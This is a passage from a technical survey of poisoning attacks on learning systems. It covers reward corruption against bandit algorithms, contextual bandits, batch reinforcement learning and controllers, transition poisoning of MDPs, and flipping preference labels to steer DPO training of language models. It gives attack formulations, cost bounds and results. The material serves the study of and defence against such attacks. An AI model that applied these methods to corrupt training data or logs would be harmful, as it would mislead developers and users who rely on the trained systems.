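These figures test the idea that the attack cost is the gap times the number of pulls. With σ = 0.1, raising the gap by 1.9 raises the cost of the fixed-margin attack by about 224, so the attacker offsets the gap about 118 times. This is close to the 126 or so pulls that the formula above gives when the margin equals σ. For Zuo's attack on UCB, the cost rises by 2.3, so the attacker offsets the gap little more than once.

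Noise affects the attack cost more for UCB than for Thompson sampling because UCB's bonus is proportional to σ. This version of Thompson sampling draws with the same variance however noisy the rewards are, so noise raises the attack cost only through the attacker's own allowance for error. The attack cost is therefore much lower for UCB than for Thompson sampling when σ = 0.1 and slightly higher when σ = 2.

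### Bounded rewards bring back the logarithm

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, prove that an attacker must change rewards by a total of order log T to make UCB suffer regret proportional to T. Zuo's attack makes UCB pull an inferior arm almost all the time with a total change of order √(log T). The two results are compatible because Rangi and colleagues require every reward the learner observes to lie between 0 and 1, while Zuo's attacker may report any number.

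The proof of the log T bound depends on the learner's exploration bonus, which Rangi and colleagues set to √(8 log t / N) for UCB, where N is the arm's number of pulls. If the learner has pulled some arm fewer than log(t/2) times by round t, that arm's index is at least 2.8, even if every recorded reward was zero. An arm with more than 8 log t pulls has a bonus below 1 and an average reward of at most 1, so its index is below 2. UCB therefore chooses the less-explored arm over any arm with that many pulls. As a result, UCB pulls each of the K arms at least log(t/2) times, whatever rewards the attacker reports, once t/(log t)² is at least 36K². For three arms, this takes about 36,000 rounds.

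These compulsory pulls protect the learner. A total change of C to an arm with N pulls shifts its average by C/N. If C is of lower order than log T, this shift is smaller than √(log t / N), so the bonus of √(8 log t / N) outweighs it, and UCB behaves much as it would without an attacker. The theorem covers totals of up to (log T)^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero. That rules out a total of √(log T) but not log T / log log T, so "order log T" slightly overstates the result.

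The argument fails without limits on the rewards. If the attacker can report −10, a neglected arm's index can be far below 2 despite its bonus, so the learner does not return to it. Zuo's attack fails when the limits apply, because its margin has to reach about 3σ√(log T), which eventually exceeds any fixed distance between the target's mean and the lowest permitted reward. If rewards in the three-arm example couldn't go below zero, the margin could never exceed the target's mean of 0.5. UCB would then pull each of the other arms about 0.36 log T times, which is only about five times in a million rounds but still grows with T.

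Rangi and colleagues draw the same distinction, citing Zuo for the attack that needs less poisoning when rewards are unbounded. The papers also use different bonuses, but that changes only the constants. The definition of success doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because Rangi and colleagues require only regret proportional to T, and an attacker who makes the learner pull an inferior target in T − o(T) rounds already achieves that.

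An attack cost of order log T is also sufficient. Rangi and colleagues describe an attack that replaces every reward from the non-target arms with zero. Against UCB, its expected cost is of order (K − 1)·log T/μ², where μ is the target arm's mean reward. UCB therefore no longer has an asymptotic disadvantage against epsilon-greedy when rewards are bounded, as clicks and ratings are, because the attack cost is of order log T for both.

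### Learners built for adversarial rewards

Learners such as Exp3 keep trying other arms far more often. Their regret can't be guaranteed to grow more slowly than √T, and the attack cost rises accordingly. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* analyzes this relationship for any learner with regret of order T^α, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1. The attacker knows α but not the algorithm. The learner receives losses instead of rewards, and both the true and false losses must lie between 0 and 1.

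If the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum, the attacker leaves the target's losses unchanged and reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner picks another arm. As with the oracle attack, the regret guarantee limits the number of these picks, here to order T^α/ρ. Each pick adds at most 1 to the attack cost, so the total is also at most of order T^α/ρ.

A target whose true loss is sometimes 1 is harder, because the attacker can't make any other arm look worse. It also has to lower the target's loss in rounds when the learner picks the target. Suppose the attacker keeps the target's loss in round t to at most 1 − t^(−s). These reductions add at most order T^(1−s) to the attack cost, while the learner picks other arms up to order T^(α+s) times. The two orders are equal when s = (1 − α)/2, which gives an attack cost of order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3 in its usual form, α is 1/2 and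 the attack cost is of order T^(3/4).

The lower bound applies to attacks that must work on every learner with regret of order T^α. Against some of these learners, any such attack must change the losses by a total of at least order T^α. Ma and Zhou give the example of Exp3 with a learning rate of order T^(−α), which changes its probabilities so slowly that an arm's reported losses must add up to order T^α before the learner largely stops choosing that arm. If the arm's true losses are all zero, the attacker must supply the whole amount. The bound matches the total change made by the attack on targets with losses below the maximum. For the harder targets, the gap between T^α and T^((1+α)/2) remains open.

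An attacker therefore needs more total reward corruption to attack a learner with a worse regret guarantee. Over a million rounds, T^α is 1,000 for α = 1/2 and about 32,000 for α = 3/4, ignoring constants. But the worse guarantee also allows regret of the same order when there is no attacker.

In Ma and Zhou's simulations of Exp3, when the target arm had a constant loss of 0.5 and the other arm a constant loss of 0, Exp3 picked the target in 1.5% of a million rounds without an attack and in 98.5% with one. The attack cost was about 14,500, hundreds of times more than for the attacks on UCB in Zuo's simulations, but Exp3 also picked the worse arm about 14,500 times without an attack. The cost roughly quadrupled between 100,000 and a million rounds, growing somewhat faster than √T. When the target's loss was always 1, the attack cost over a million rounds was about 114,000, and Exp3 picked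 the target in 92.4% of them.

Restoring low regret wouldn't necessarily stop this kind of attack. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 1 − 1/√T. A learner that picks the worse arm in every round has regret of only √T, which is within Exp3's guarantee. An attacker who wants that arm chosen can therefore succeed completely without pushing the learner's regret above the guarantee.

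Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 designed to tolerate corruption up to a budget fixed in advance. In the problem with losses of 0.5 and 0, ExpRb with an assumed budget of √T picked the target in 98.3% of a million rounds, at an attack cost of about 17,300. With an assumed budget of T^0.9, the share fell to 63.2% and the attack cost rose to about 368,000. However, ExpRb no longer has the √T regret guarantee of ordinary Exp3 when the assumed budget is that large.

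## Poisoning stored data before the learner trains

An attacker who edits a stored log can read every reward before changing any of them, so it can calculate the smallest changes that will make the attack succeed. But it cannot discourage the learner from pulling the other arms, as an online attacker does, because the pulls have already happened. The size of the changes it needs therefore depends on how often each arm appears in the log.

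### From two optimisation problems to one

Let r⁰ be the list of true rewards in the log and r the poisoned list. The attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to: the learner trained on r chooses the target.

Here ‖·‖ is the norm, usually the square root of the sum of squares. The constraint contains a second optimisation problem, because training means finding the estimates that best fit r. In general, the attacker must retrain the learner for every list of rewards it considers. But if a formula gives the trained estimates directly, the attacker can substitute the formula for the training and solve a single problem.

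Bandit learners make this easy because their estimates are averages, which are linear in the rewards. Liu and Shroff write m_a for the number of times the log contains arm a and μ̃_a for the arm's average after poisoning. For epsilon-greedy, the constraint for every other arm a is

μ̃_target ≥ μ̃_a + ξ,

where ξ is a small positive margin. For UCB it is

μ̃_target + 3σ√(log(T+1) / m_target) ≥ μ̃_a + 3σ√(log(T+1) / m_a) + ξ.

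The bonuses depend only on the counts, so the attacker can treat them as constants. Both problems are quadratic programs with linear constraints, which standard software solves exactly. A solution always exists, since the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards as far as necessary.

Thompson sampling picks arms at random, so the attacker can only limit the probability δ that the learner picks another arm in the next round. The exact probability is an awkward integral. Liu and Shroff replace it with an upper bound, the sum of the probabilities that each other arm's draw beats the target's:

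Σₐ Φ( (μ̃_a − μ̃_target) / (σ√(1/m_a + 1/m_target)) ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This constraint is convex as long as no other arm's average exceeds the target's. Because it is stricter than necessary, the resulting attack may cost more than the true minimum.

Liu and Shroff's own formula has σ³ in place of σ, because their version of Thompson sampling divides each average by σ² before drawing samples. With σ = 0.1, this makes the differences between averages 100 times larger. Their learner therefore explores much less than the standard one, so the attacker needs a smaller lead.

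### Two arms by hand

Suppose a log of 1,000 rounds contains 990 pulls of arm 1, averaging 0.9, and 10 pulls of the target, averaging 0.5. Against epsilon-greedy with a margin of 0.001, the attacker must shift the averages by D = 0.401 relative to each other. The cheapest way to move one arm's average is to change all its rewards equally. So the attacker lowers each reward of arm 1 by x, raises each reward of the target by y, and solves

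minimise 990x² + 10y² subject to x + y = D.

At the minimum, 990x = 10y, so x = 0.01D and y = 0.99D. The norm of the changes is D√(990 × 10 / 1000), or about 1.26. With σ = 0.1, the norm of the true rewards is about 28.5.

The same calculation works for the other two learners, with a different D. For Thompson sampling, the figures below use the standard version and δ = 0.05.

| Learner | D | Added to each target reward | Subtracted from each reward of arm 1 | Norm of changes, as a share of the norm of the rewards |
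|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.004 | 4.4% |
| UCB | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.002 | 2.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.452 | 0.448 | 0.005 | 5.0% |

The attacker changes each target reward far more than each arm 1 reward, although raising the target is the method that requires more change online. Here the attacker has only ten target rewards to raise, while lowering arm 1 alone would mean changing 990 rewards, with a norm ten times as large. If the attacker minimised the total change instead of the norm, it would leave arm 1 alone and add 0.401 to each of the ten target rewards.

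UCB needs the smallest change because the rarely pulled target already has a large exploration bonus. A log that UCB had collected itself would be even easier to poison, because UCB keeps returning to an arm until that arm's index falls just below the leader's. With these averages, it would have pulled the target about four times, leaving the target's index only 0.03 below the leader's.

Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials with five arms, 1,000 rounds and σ = 0.1. The target arm's mean reward was 0, and they drew the other means at random between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. The norm of the changes to the rewards was less than 10% of the norm of the rewards themselves for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

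Success here is defined only by the learner's next choice. In the two-arm example, the attack on epsilon-greedy raises the target's average to 0.897, just above arm 1's 0.896. If the learner then pulls the target and records a true reward of 0.5, the target's average drops to 0.861 and the learner goes back to arm 1. If a site updates its algorithm only at night, the attack lasts a full day, and then the attacker has to edit the log again.

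### Choosing which visitors see the target

Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, had already used this approach against learners that tailor their choices to the visitor. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a list of numbers x describing the visitor, called the context, before it picks an arm. It predicts the reward of arm a as x·θ̂_a, where

θ̂_a = (X_aᵀX_a + λI)⁻¹ X_aᵀ y_a.

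X_a contains the contexts in which the learner pulled arm a, y_a contains the rewards, and λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. The learner adds an exploration bonus to each prediction and picks the arm with the highest total. In the versions that Ma and colleagues attack, the bonus does not depend on the logged rewards. Because θ̂_a is also linear in y_a, the attacker's problem is again a quadratic program. The attacker now aims only to make the learner choose the target arm for one chosen context, such as readers with particular political views.

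The attack is impossible only when the visitor's context is orthogonal to every logged context for both the target arm and some other arm, and the other arm's bonus plus the attacker's margin exceeds the target's bonus. In that case both predictions are zero whatever the rewards, so the bonuses alone decide between the two arms. More data usually removes these exceptions, so a learner with a long and varied log is open to attack for almost any visitor.

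Ma and colleagues tested the attack on click records from 8,000 visits to Yahoo's front page, covering 20 articles. Each reward had to be 0 or 1, which turns the quadratic program into a much harder combinatorial problem. They therefore solved an easier version that allowed any value between 0 and 1, then rounded the results. They tried 10,000 rounding thresholds and, among those for which the attack succeeded, kept the one that changed the fewest rewards. For each of three contexts, the target was the article with the lowest index.

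| Times the context occurs in the test data | False clicks added to the log | Share of test visitors for whom the chosen article changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,508 | 82 | 54% |
| 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 19 | 50% |

All three attacks succeeded, and they only added clicks to the target article. Two of them, including the attack on a context that occurs only once, also changed which article about half of all visitors would see. An attacker who wants to mislead one small group may therefore cause a shift that the site's operators would notice. In simulations with random contexts, the median share of contexts affected this way fell from 43.5% to 3.5% as the number of features grew.

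In a separate simulation with five arms and ten features, the median ratio of the norm of the changes to the norm of the rewards was 0.26. Ma and colleagues interpret this as manipulating about 26% of the rewards, but the ratio measures the size of the changes, not how many rewards the attacker altered.

### Poisoning a whole policy

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, applied the method to learners that must choose an action in every state. Their learner first estimates a model of the environment from the log. It takes the frequency of each transition as its probability and the average reward for each state and action as the expected reward. Then it computes the best policy for that model. The attacker changes only the rewards, so the estimated transitions stay fixed. (An attacker who can change the environment itself has more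 options.)

Bellman's equation contains a maximum over actions, which would normally make the attacker's problem hard. But the attacker already knows which action must come out best in each state. It can replace the maximum with the value of the target action and require that action to win by a margin ε:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π_target(s′)),

Q(s, π_target(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a.

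Here R̂ and P̂ are the learner's estimates and π_target is the target policy. All the constraints are linear in the rewards and the values, so the problem is convex.

The attack problem also has a solution for every target policy, provided the log contains every action in every state at least once. To prove this, Ma and colleagues give every target action the value ε and every other action the value 0. They then use Bellman's equation to find the rewards that produce those values, which are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the others.

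The cheapest attack depends on Δ, the largest amount by which any other action's value exceeds the target action's in any state, plus the margin. If this amount is positive, the total change to the rewards lies between

½(1 − γ)·Δ·n_min and ½(1 + γ)·Δ·T,

where T is the number of records and n_min is the smallest number of records for any state and action. If every state and action makes up a fixed share of the log, both bounds grow in proportion to T. The logarithmic cost of online attacks therefore does not carry over to such logs, because the attacker cannot reduce the number of records it has to overcome.

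In a small example with two states and two actions, staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. The target policy is to move every time. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, the attack that changes the rewards least, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes, swaps them, so moving earns 1 and staying earns 0.

In a grid-world experiment by Ma and colleagues, the best policy took a detour to the goal to avoid cells with a penalty of 10. The attacker wanted the learner to take the shorter route through two of those cells. When the attack minimised the total change to the rewards, it altered only one, adding 3.27 to the reward for the action "go up" at the goal, where the learner could repeat the action for ever. Discounting made this stream of rewards worth more the sooner it began, so the learner accepted the two penalties to reach it earlier.

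The second type of learner is a linear-quadratic controller, a standard tool in engineering. It models the next state as a linear function of the current state and the control signal, plus noise, and the loss as quadratic. The best control signal is then Ks + k, where s is the state, K is a matrix and k is a vector. An attacker cannot impose an arbitrary policy on this learner, since the target must be the best policy for some quadratic loss. Ma and colleagues ensure this by choosing a loss that suits the attacker and computing the target policy from it.

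This learner's estimates have no simple closed form because it fits the loss under constraints that keep the control problem well defined. The attacker therefore drops those constraints from the learner's fitting problem and separately requires the fitted loss to satisfy them. The resulting problem is convex, and its solutions all work against the real learner, but they may not include the attack that changes the data least.

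Ma and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated vehicle with a log of 400 steps. The clean policy steered the vehicle to (0, 0), and the attack made the learned policy steer it close to (0, 1). The changes to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. When they minimised the total change instead, the attack altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. The target policy had almost the same K as the clean one, so the attack mainly had to change k, which sets where the vehicle comes to rest.

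### Flipping preference labels

Developers often train language models on human comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these labels without first fitting a reward function. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by Chenye Yang, Weiyu Xu and Lifeng Lai, analyses attacks that reverse some of the labels in a fixed dataset.

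An attacker can do much less by changing a preference label than by changing a numerical score. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 70 prefer A. Without regularisation, DPO fits this 70% share, so the attacker must flip 21 labels before training favours B over A relative to the starting model. If the learner instead averaged 100 numerical scores with no upper limit, the attacker could reverse the ranking by changing one score.

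Yang, Xu and Lai assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. The attacker knows the features. Training adjusts the weights until the gradient of the loss is zero. The main result is that flipping label i adds a fixed vector to this gradient, whatever the current weights:

vᵢ = oᵢ · β · (ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, a′)).

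Here oᵢ is the original label, which is +1 if the person preferred response a to a′ and −1 otherwise. The function ψ gives the features of a response to prompt s, and β is a constant in the DPO loss.

The two-level problem therefore reduces to a single level, even though no formula gives the trained weights. The attacker computes the gradient g of the clean loss at the weights it wants the learner to adopt. It then looks for the smallest set of labels whose flips would change that gradient by −g in total. Flipping those labels makes the gradient zero at the target weights, and the regularised loss has only one point where the gradient is zero.

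The problem is hard because the attacker can use each vector only once and cannot scale it. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. The clicks in the Yahoo experiment were also all-or-nothing, but there the attacker only had to put one article ahead of the others, while here the vectors must add up to a particular point, at least approximately.

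Yang, Xu and Lai prove that an exact attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. They also give conditions that rule out every attack with K flips on a given target. One such condition is

‖g‖ − tolerance > √K · ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix formed by the vectors vᵢ, and the tolerance is the error in the gradient that the attacker accepts. A related condition shows that attacks are harder when the comparisons differ from one another, because their vectors then reinforce each other less. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) has since proposed a defence.

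Yang, Xu and Lai offer two methods for finding which labels to flip: a slower one based on lattices and a fast greedy search. They tested both on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from a small frozen language model. Both methods found all seven flips that defined the target. Retraining on the poisoned labels moved the policy about 0.224 from the clean one. In their experiments on this dataset, the poisoned policies ended up about 0.012 from their targets.

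These tests favoured the attacker. The researchers constructed each target by flipping some labels, so they knew in advance that a successful attack existed. The experiments show that the methods can recover a hidden set of flips, but not that an attacker could reach a policy chosen for its harmful behaviour. Seven flips is also 14% of a 50-label dataset.

The proofs do not extend to full language models. In a neural network, the vector that a flip adds to the gradient usually changes as the weights change during training. An attacker could still choose flips that make the gradient zero at the target weights, but training might settle somewhere else.

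## Teaching a policy by changing rewards or transitions

Changing an environment so that an agent adopts a chosen policy was studied as a way to offer incentives before it was studied as an attack. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) called this problem policy teaching. An "interested party", such as a teacher who hands out gold stars or a firm that discounts its products, offers incentives to an agent that plans in an MDP. The interested party adds a non-negative incentive to the reward of each state and must keep the expected total within a budget.

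If the interested party has already chosen a policy, a linear program can find the incentives, but finding the most valuable policy within the budget is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes prove this using the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. In their version, the agent decides whether to carry each item and loses reward equal to the weight of each one it carries. The interested party gets the item's value and pays the agent just enough to offset the weight. Choosing which items to pay for is then the knapsack problem, with the budget as the size of the bag.

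If the interested party does not know the agent's reward function, it can try different incentives, watch how the agent responds and rule out reward functions that do not fit its responses. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, took the same approach when the desired policy is fixed in advance.

An attacker with a target policy has an easier version of this problem because it doesn't have to search for a policy. It also has more power than the interested party, who can only add rewards and so has to keep adding them for as long as the agent complies. An attacker can instead lower the rewards of other actions or change which states those actions lead to.

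### A target policy that wins by a margin

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) treats attacks on rewards and attacks on transitions separately. The extended version (Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021) adds attacks that change both, as well as discounted rewards.

Let ρ(π) be the long-run average reward of policy π. The attack succeeds if, in the altered environment,

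ρ(π_target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π.

The attacker wants the altered environment closest to the original that satisfies this condition. For reward changes, distance is a norm of the vector of changes, which has one entry for each state-action pair. The margin ε rules out ties, which a planner could break in favour of another policy.

The full condition has too many constraints to check, because every other policy adds one, and with 100 states and two actions there are about 10³⁰ other policies. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. In this example there are 100.

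The proof uses Q(s, a), which here means the total reward, over and above the policy's long-run average, from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Write ρ(s, a) for the average reward of the neighbour that takes a in s, and w(s, a) for the share of its steps that this neighbour spends in s. Then

ρ(π_target) − ρ(s, a) = w(s, a) · (Q(s, π_target(s)) − Q(s, a)),

where the Q values are those of the target policy. So a neighbour loses the same amount each time it deviates, and its average falls by that amount times the frequency of its visits to s. The rest takes three steps.

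1. If the target beats all its neighbours, its own action has the highest Q in every state. That makes it the best policy overall.
2. Take any policy that differs from the target in several states. Since the target is better, there must be at least one of those states where switching back to the target's action raises the average reward.
3. Keep switching back until only one difference remains. The result is a neighbour that does at least as well as the policy from step 2, and the target beats this neighbour by ε.

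The attacker's problem is therefore to

minimise ‖R − R⁰‖ subject to: ρ(π_target) ≥ ρ(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π_target(s),

where R⁰ holds the original rewards. An attacker who changes transitions minimises the distance between transition probabilities instead.

### Changing the rewards

If the transitions stay fixed, so does the share of time that each policy spends in each state. Every average reward is then a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, so the constraints are linear and the problem is convex. It also always has a solution. One that works is to leave the target's own rewards alone and subtract from every other action

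χ(s, a) = max{ (ρ(s, a) − ρ(π_target) + ε) / w(s, a), 0 }.

A bandit has only one state, so w is 1 and this is the amount the oracle attack subtracts from a non-target arm's reward. With more states, the attacker has to divide by w because a lower reward in s affects the neighbour only when it visits s.

This is the cheapest attack that does not touch the target's own rewards, whichever norm the attacker uses. Call it the restricted attack. An unrestricted attacker, who may also raise the target's rewards, can sometimes manage with smaller changes. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the size of the smallest unrestricted attack lies between

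(α/2) · (the largest χ(s, a)) and ‖χ‖.

The upper bound is the cost of the restricted attack. In the lower bound, α measures how similar the consequences of different actions are. The overlap between two state-action pairs is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if both pairs lead to the same states with the same probabilities and 0 if they never lead to the same state. α is the smallest overlap between any two pairs. When α is high, the agent's current action has little influence on its next state, so changing later rewards cannot do much to alter how its current actions rank.

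The bounds can be far apart. In the test environments of Rakhsha and colleagues, α is 0.1, so the upper bound on the largest single change is 20 times the lower bound. If every action has a deterministic outcome and some of the outcomes differ, α is 0 and the lower bound is uninformative.

### A robot with two rooms

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a workshop and 0 for each step in a corridor. At each step it heads for one of the two, and wherever it starts, it ends up there with probability 0.9 and in the other with probability 0.1. Always heading for the workshop earns 0.9 per step on average. The attacker wants the robot to always head for the corridor, which earns 0.1 per step on average, and chooses a margin of 0.1.

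The target has two neighbours. One heads for whichever room it is already in, and the other always heads for the opposite room. Both spend half their time in each room, so they earn 0.5 and visit the state where they deviate in half of all steps. That gives

χ = (0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1) / 0.5 = 1

in each room. The restricted attack therefore subtracts 1 from the reward for heading for the workshop, in both rooms. The table compares it with two unrestricted attacks, one that minimises the largest change and one that minimises the sum of the changes.

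| | Original | Restricted attack | Smallest largest change | Smallest total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In workshop, head for workshop | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| In workshop, head for corridor | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| In corridor, head for workshop | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| In corridor, head for corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Average reward of target | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average reward of best other policy | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

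The best policy in the original environment is to always head for the workshop, which differs from the target policy in both rooms. None of the constraints involves this policy, but the restricted attack lowers its average to −0.1, well below the target's.

Allowing changes to the target's rewards halves the largest change, from 1 to 0.5. With α = 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that the largest change lies between 0.1 and 1. Minimising the sum of the changes instead leaves two of the four rewards unchanged and reduces the sum from 2 to about 1.1.

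### Changing the transitions

In some applications, transitions are a more natural target than rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues mention stock control and conversational agents, whose state is the history of the conversation.

An attack that changes only the transitions can be impossible. If every action in every state earns the same reward, then every policy does too, and no change to the transitions can make one policy better than the others. The attack is also impossible if the rewards differ by less than the margin.

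Attacks that change transitions are also harder to compute. Changing the transitions changes how often each policy visits each state, so these frequencies become unknowns too. The constraints multiply them by the unknown transition probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex. Rakhsha and colleagues also require every transition to keep at least a fraction δ of its original probability, so that every state remains reachable.

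The restricted version, which leaves the target's own transitions alone, is much easier. The time the target policy takes to get from any state to any other is then fixed, and the attacker can work it out beforehand. A neighbour deviates in s, lands in some state and follows the target until it is back in s, so

1 / w(s, a) = 1 + Σ P(s, a, s′) · (expected steps from s′ back to s under the target policy),

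where the sum runs over all states s′ other than s. The right-hand side is linear in the transition probabilities, and so are the constraints. The problem even splits into a separate small one for each state and non-target action.

In the two-room example, though, the restricted attack can give the target policy only a very small margin. The target policy ends up in the workshop in 10% of steps by accident, so the attacker has to make heading for the workshop succeed less than 10% of the time to make it look worse. Even if a robot trying to stay in the workshop always ends up in the corridor, the neighbour that heads for the room it is already in earns 1/11, or about 0.091, against the target's 0.1, so the margin can't exceed about 0.009. For a margin of 0.005, the attacker has to cut the success rate of heading for the workshop from 90% to 4.7% when the robot starts in the workshop and 9.4%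 when it starts in the corridor.

Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the restricted attack to exist. For every action that needs changing, it requires

β(s, a) ≥ ε · (1 + D_target).

D_target is the largest expected number of steps between two states under the target policy, which here is ten, from the corridor to the workshop. β(s, a) is roughly how much worse off the agent would be if action a sent it straight to the least valuable state instead of following the target. More exactly, it is the target action's advantage in immediate reward, plus the average value of its next state minus the lowest value of any state, minus a small term for the fraction δ that the attacker has to leave in place. In the example, β is just under 0.1 and the condition allows margins up to about 0.009, which is the true limit.

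When the condition holds, the attack can divert part of each offending action's probability to the least valuable state. The fraction it needs to divert is at most

Λ(s, a) = (χ₀(s, a) + ε · (1 + D_target)) / (χ₀(s, a) + β(s, a)),

where χ₀ is χ with the margin set to zero. The numerator is the total fall in Q that the attack needs, and the denominator is the fall it would get by diverting everything it is allowed to. Since moving probability lowers one entry and raises another, the change in transitions is at most 2‖Λ‖. With a margin of 0.005, Λ is 0.95 in both rooms.

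The lower bound is much weaker. The change in transitions, multiplied by the largest absolute state value, must be at least (δα/2) times the largest χ₀. With δ = 0.0001, which Rakhsha and colleagues use in their experiments, the bound is less than 0.00001 for the robot. But any successful attack on the robot's transitions needs a change of at least 0.8, where the maximum is 2.

An unrestricted attacker can reach the margin of 0.1 by making each action succeed only 40% of the time. Heading for the corridor then leads to the workshop 60% of the time, so the target policy earns 0.6, while either neighbour earns 0.5. But a robot that learns in this environment also spends 60% of its time in the workshop. Because a target policy specifies actions and not their results, an attacker who wanted the robot in the corridor would fail. The same attack would succeed against a planner, which works from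 a false description and then acts in the real environment.

### Changing both together

The joint attack needs a common scale for reward and transition changes. Rakhsha and colleagues weight each unit of reward change by C_r and each unit of transition change by C_p, and use C_r = 3 and C_p = 1 in their experiments. With those weights, subtracting 0.1 from the robot's reward for an action counts as 0.3, and moving a probability of 0.1 from the workshop to the corridor counts as 0.2. Under the target policy, being in the workshop is worth 1 more than being in the corridor, so both changes lower the action's value by 0.1, but changing transitions does so with a smaller weighted change.

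In general, moving probability away from a state is worthwhile only if the state's value exceeds that of the least valuable state by more than some threshold. Without discounting, the threshold is 2C_p/C_r, or about 0.67 with these weights. The attack used to derive the upper bound changes transitions as long as this condition holds, then lowers rewards to make up the rest.

An optimal joint attack never has a higher attack cost than an optimal attack on rewards or transitions alone, since the attacker can leave either one unchanged. The reduction in attack cost depends on the weights. With C_r = 1, reducing the robot's reward would have a lower attack cost than changing its transitions.

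### A learner that trains in the altered environment

A learner that trains online is never given a description of the environment. The attacker computes the altered environment in advance and then supplies the reward or the next state from it at each step. To the learner, this is an ordinary MDP in which the target policy is the best one.

Rakhsha and colleagues bound the deviations by the same argument as for the oracle attack. Each time the learner departs from the target policy, it gives up at least ε/w_max in value, where w_max is the largest w(s, a) in the altered environment. If its regret there is R(T), the expected number of deviations is at most

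(w_max / ε) · (E[R(T)] + 2·V_max),

where V_max is the largest absolute state value under the target policy. The second term allows for rewards the learner has yet to collect, or has collected early, because of the states in which it starts and stops.

The restricted attack changes nothing when the learner follows the target. Its expected total cost is therefore at most the largest χ(s, a) times this bound, and the average cost per step shrinks towards zero for any no-regret learner. For the robot, each deviation loses at least 0.2, so both the expected number of deviations and the total change to the rewards are at most 5·E[R(T)] + 9. Like raising the target arm's rewards in a bandit, the unrestricted attack that minimises the largest change is a poor choice because it alters the reward at every step, here by 0.5.

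How much the guarantee is worth depends on the learner's own. The extended version quotes a bound for UCRL, an algorithm that extends the idea of UCB to MDPs. With probability 0.95, its regret is at most

34 · D · |S| · √(|A| · T · log(20T)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the longest expected journey between two states when the agent takes the fastest route. For the robot D is about 1.1, which gives a regret of up to 438,000 over a million steps and up to 2.2 million deviations. That is more than the number of steps. The guarantee says nothing until about 5.3 million steps, and it takes about 80 billion to bring the permitted deviations below 1%. Since these are worst-case figures, a real learner may settle far sooner, but only experiments can show it.

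An attack on transitions weakens the guarantee further because it makes some states harder to reach. With the restricted attack and its margin of 0.005, the robot's fastest route from the corridor to the workshop takes ten steps on average, so D rises from 1.1 to 10. The larger D and the smaller margin together make the bound on deviations more than 300 times as large. Rakhsha and colleagues warn that a very small δ can have this effect and advise choosing δ with the length of training in mind.

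For discounted rewards, the analysis counts the learner's suboptimal steps instead of its regret. Q-learning with a constant exploration rate keeps taking suboptimal steps, so their share of all steps levels off above zero, as does the attacker's average cost.

### The experiments

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks in two small simulated environments. The first is a chain of four states in which the agent moves left or right. The agent earns 0.5 per step in the two middle states and −0.5 at one end, and the researchers varied the reward at the other end from −5 to 5. The target policy was to move right in every state. The second environment, modelled on a navigation task, has nine states with two actions each. In both environments, an action works as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random.

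Against a planning agent, Rakhsha and colleagues raised the margin from 0 to 1 and measured the largest change to any state and action. Attacks on rewards always succeeded, but needed larger changes as the margin rose. In the chain, attacks on transitions alone became infeasible above a margin of 0.85 for average rewards and 0.75 with a discount factor of 0.99. The true limits may be somewhat higher, because they could solve this problem only approximately, by trying a set of altered transitions that favour the target and solving the restricted problem for each. Attacking both together could require much smaller changes than attacking either alone, and unrestricted attacks could require much smaller changes than restricted ones.

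The ranking of the two attacks reversed against online learners. In results averaged over 20 runs, with a margin of 0.1 and an end reward of −2.5, the restricted attack made UCRL follow the target policy, and its average cost kept falling. The total cost of the unrestricted attack grew in proportion to the number of steps. The results for Q-learning with a 0.1% exploration rate were similar, except that deviations and costs levelled off as the theory predicts. The attacker used no knowledge of either algorithm. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that two learners are too few to show which kinds are most vulnerable.

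They also timed the computation on longer versions of the chain:

| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
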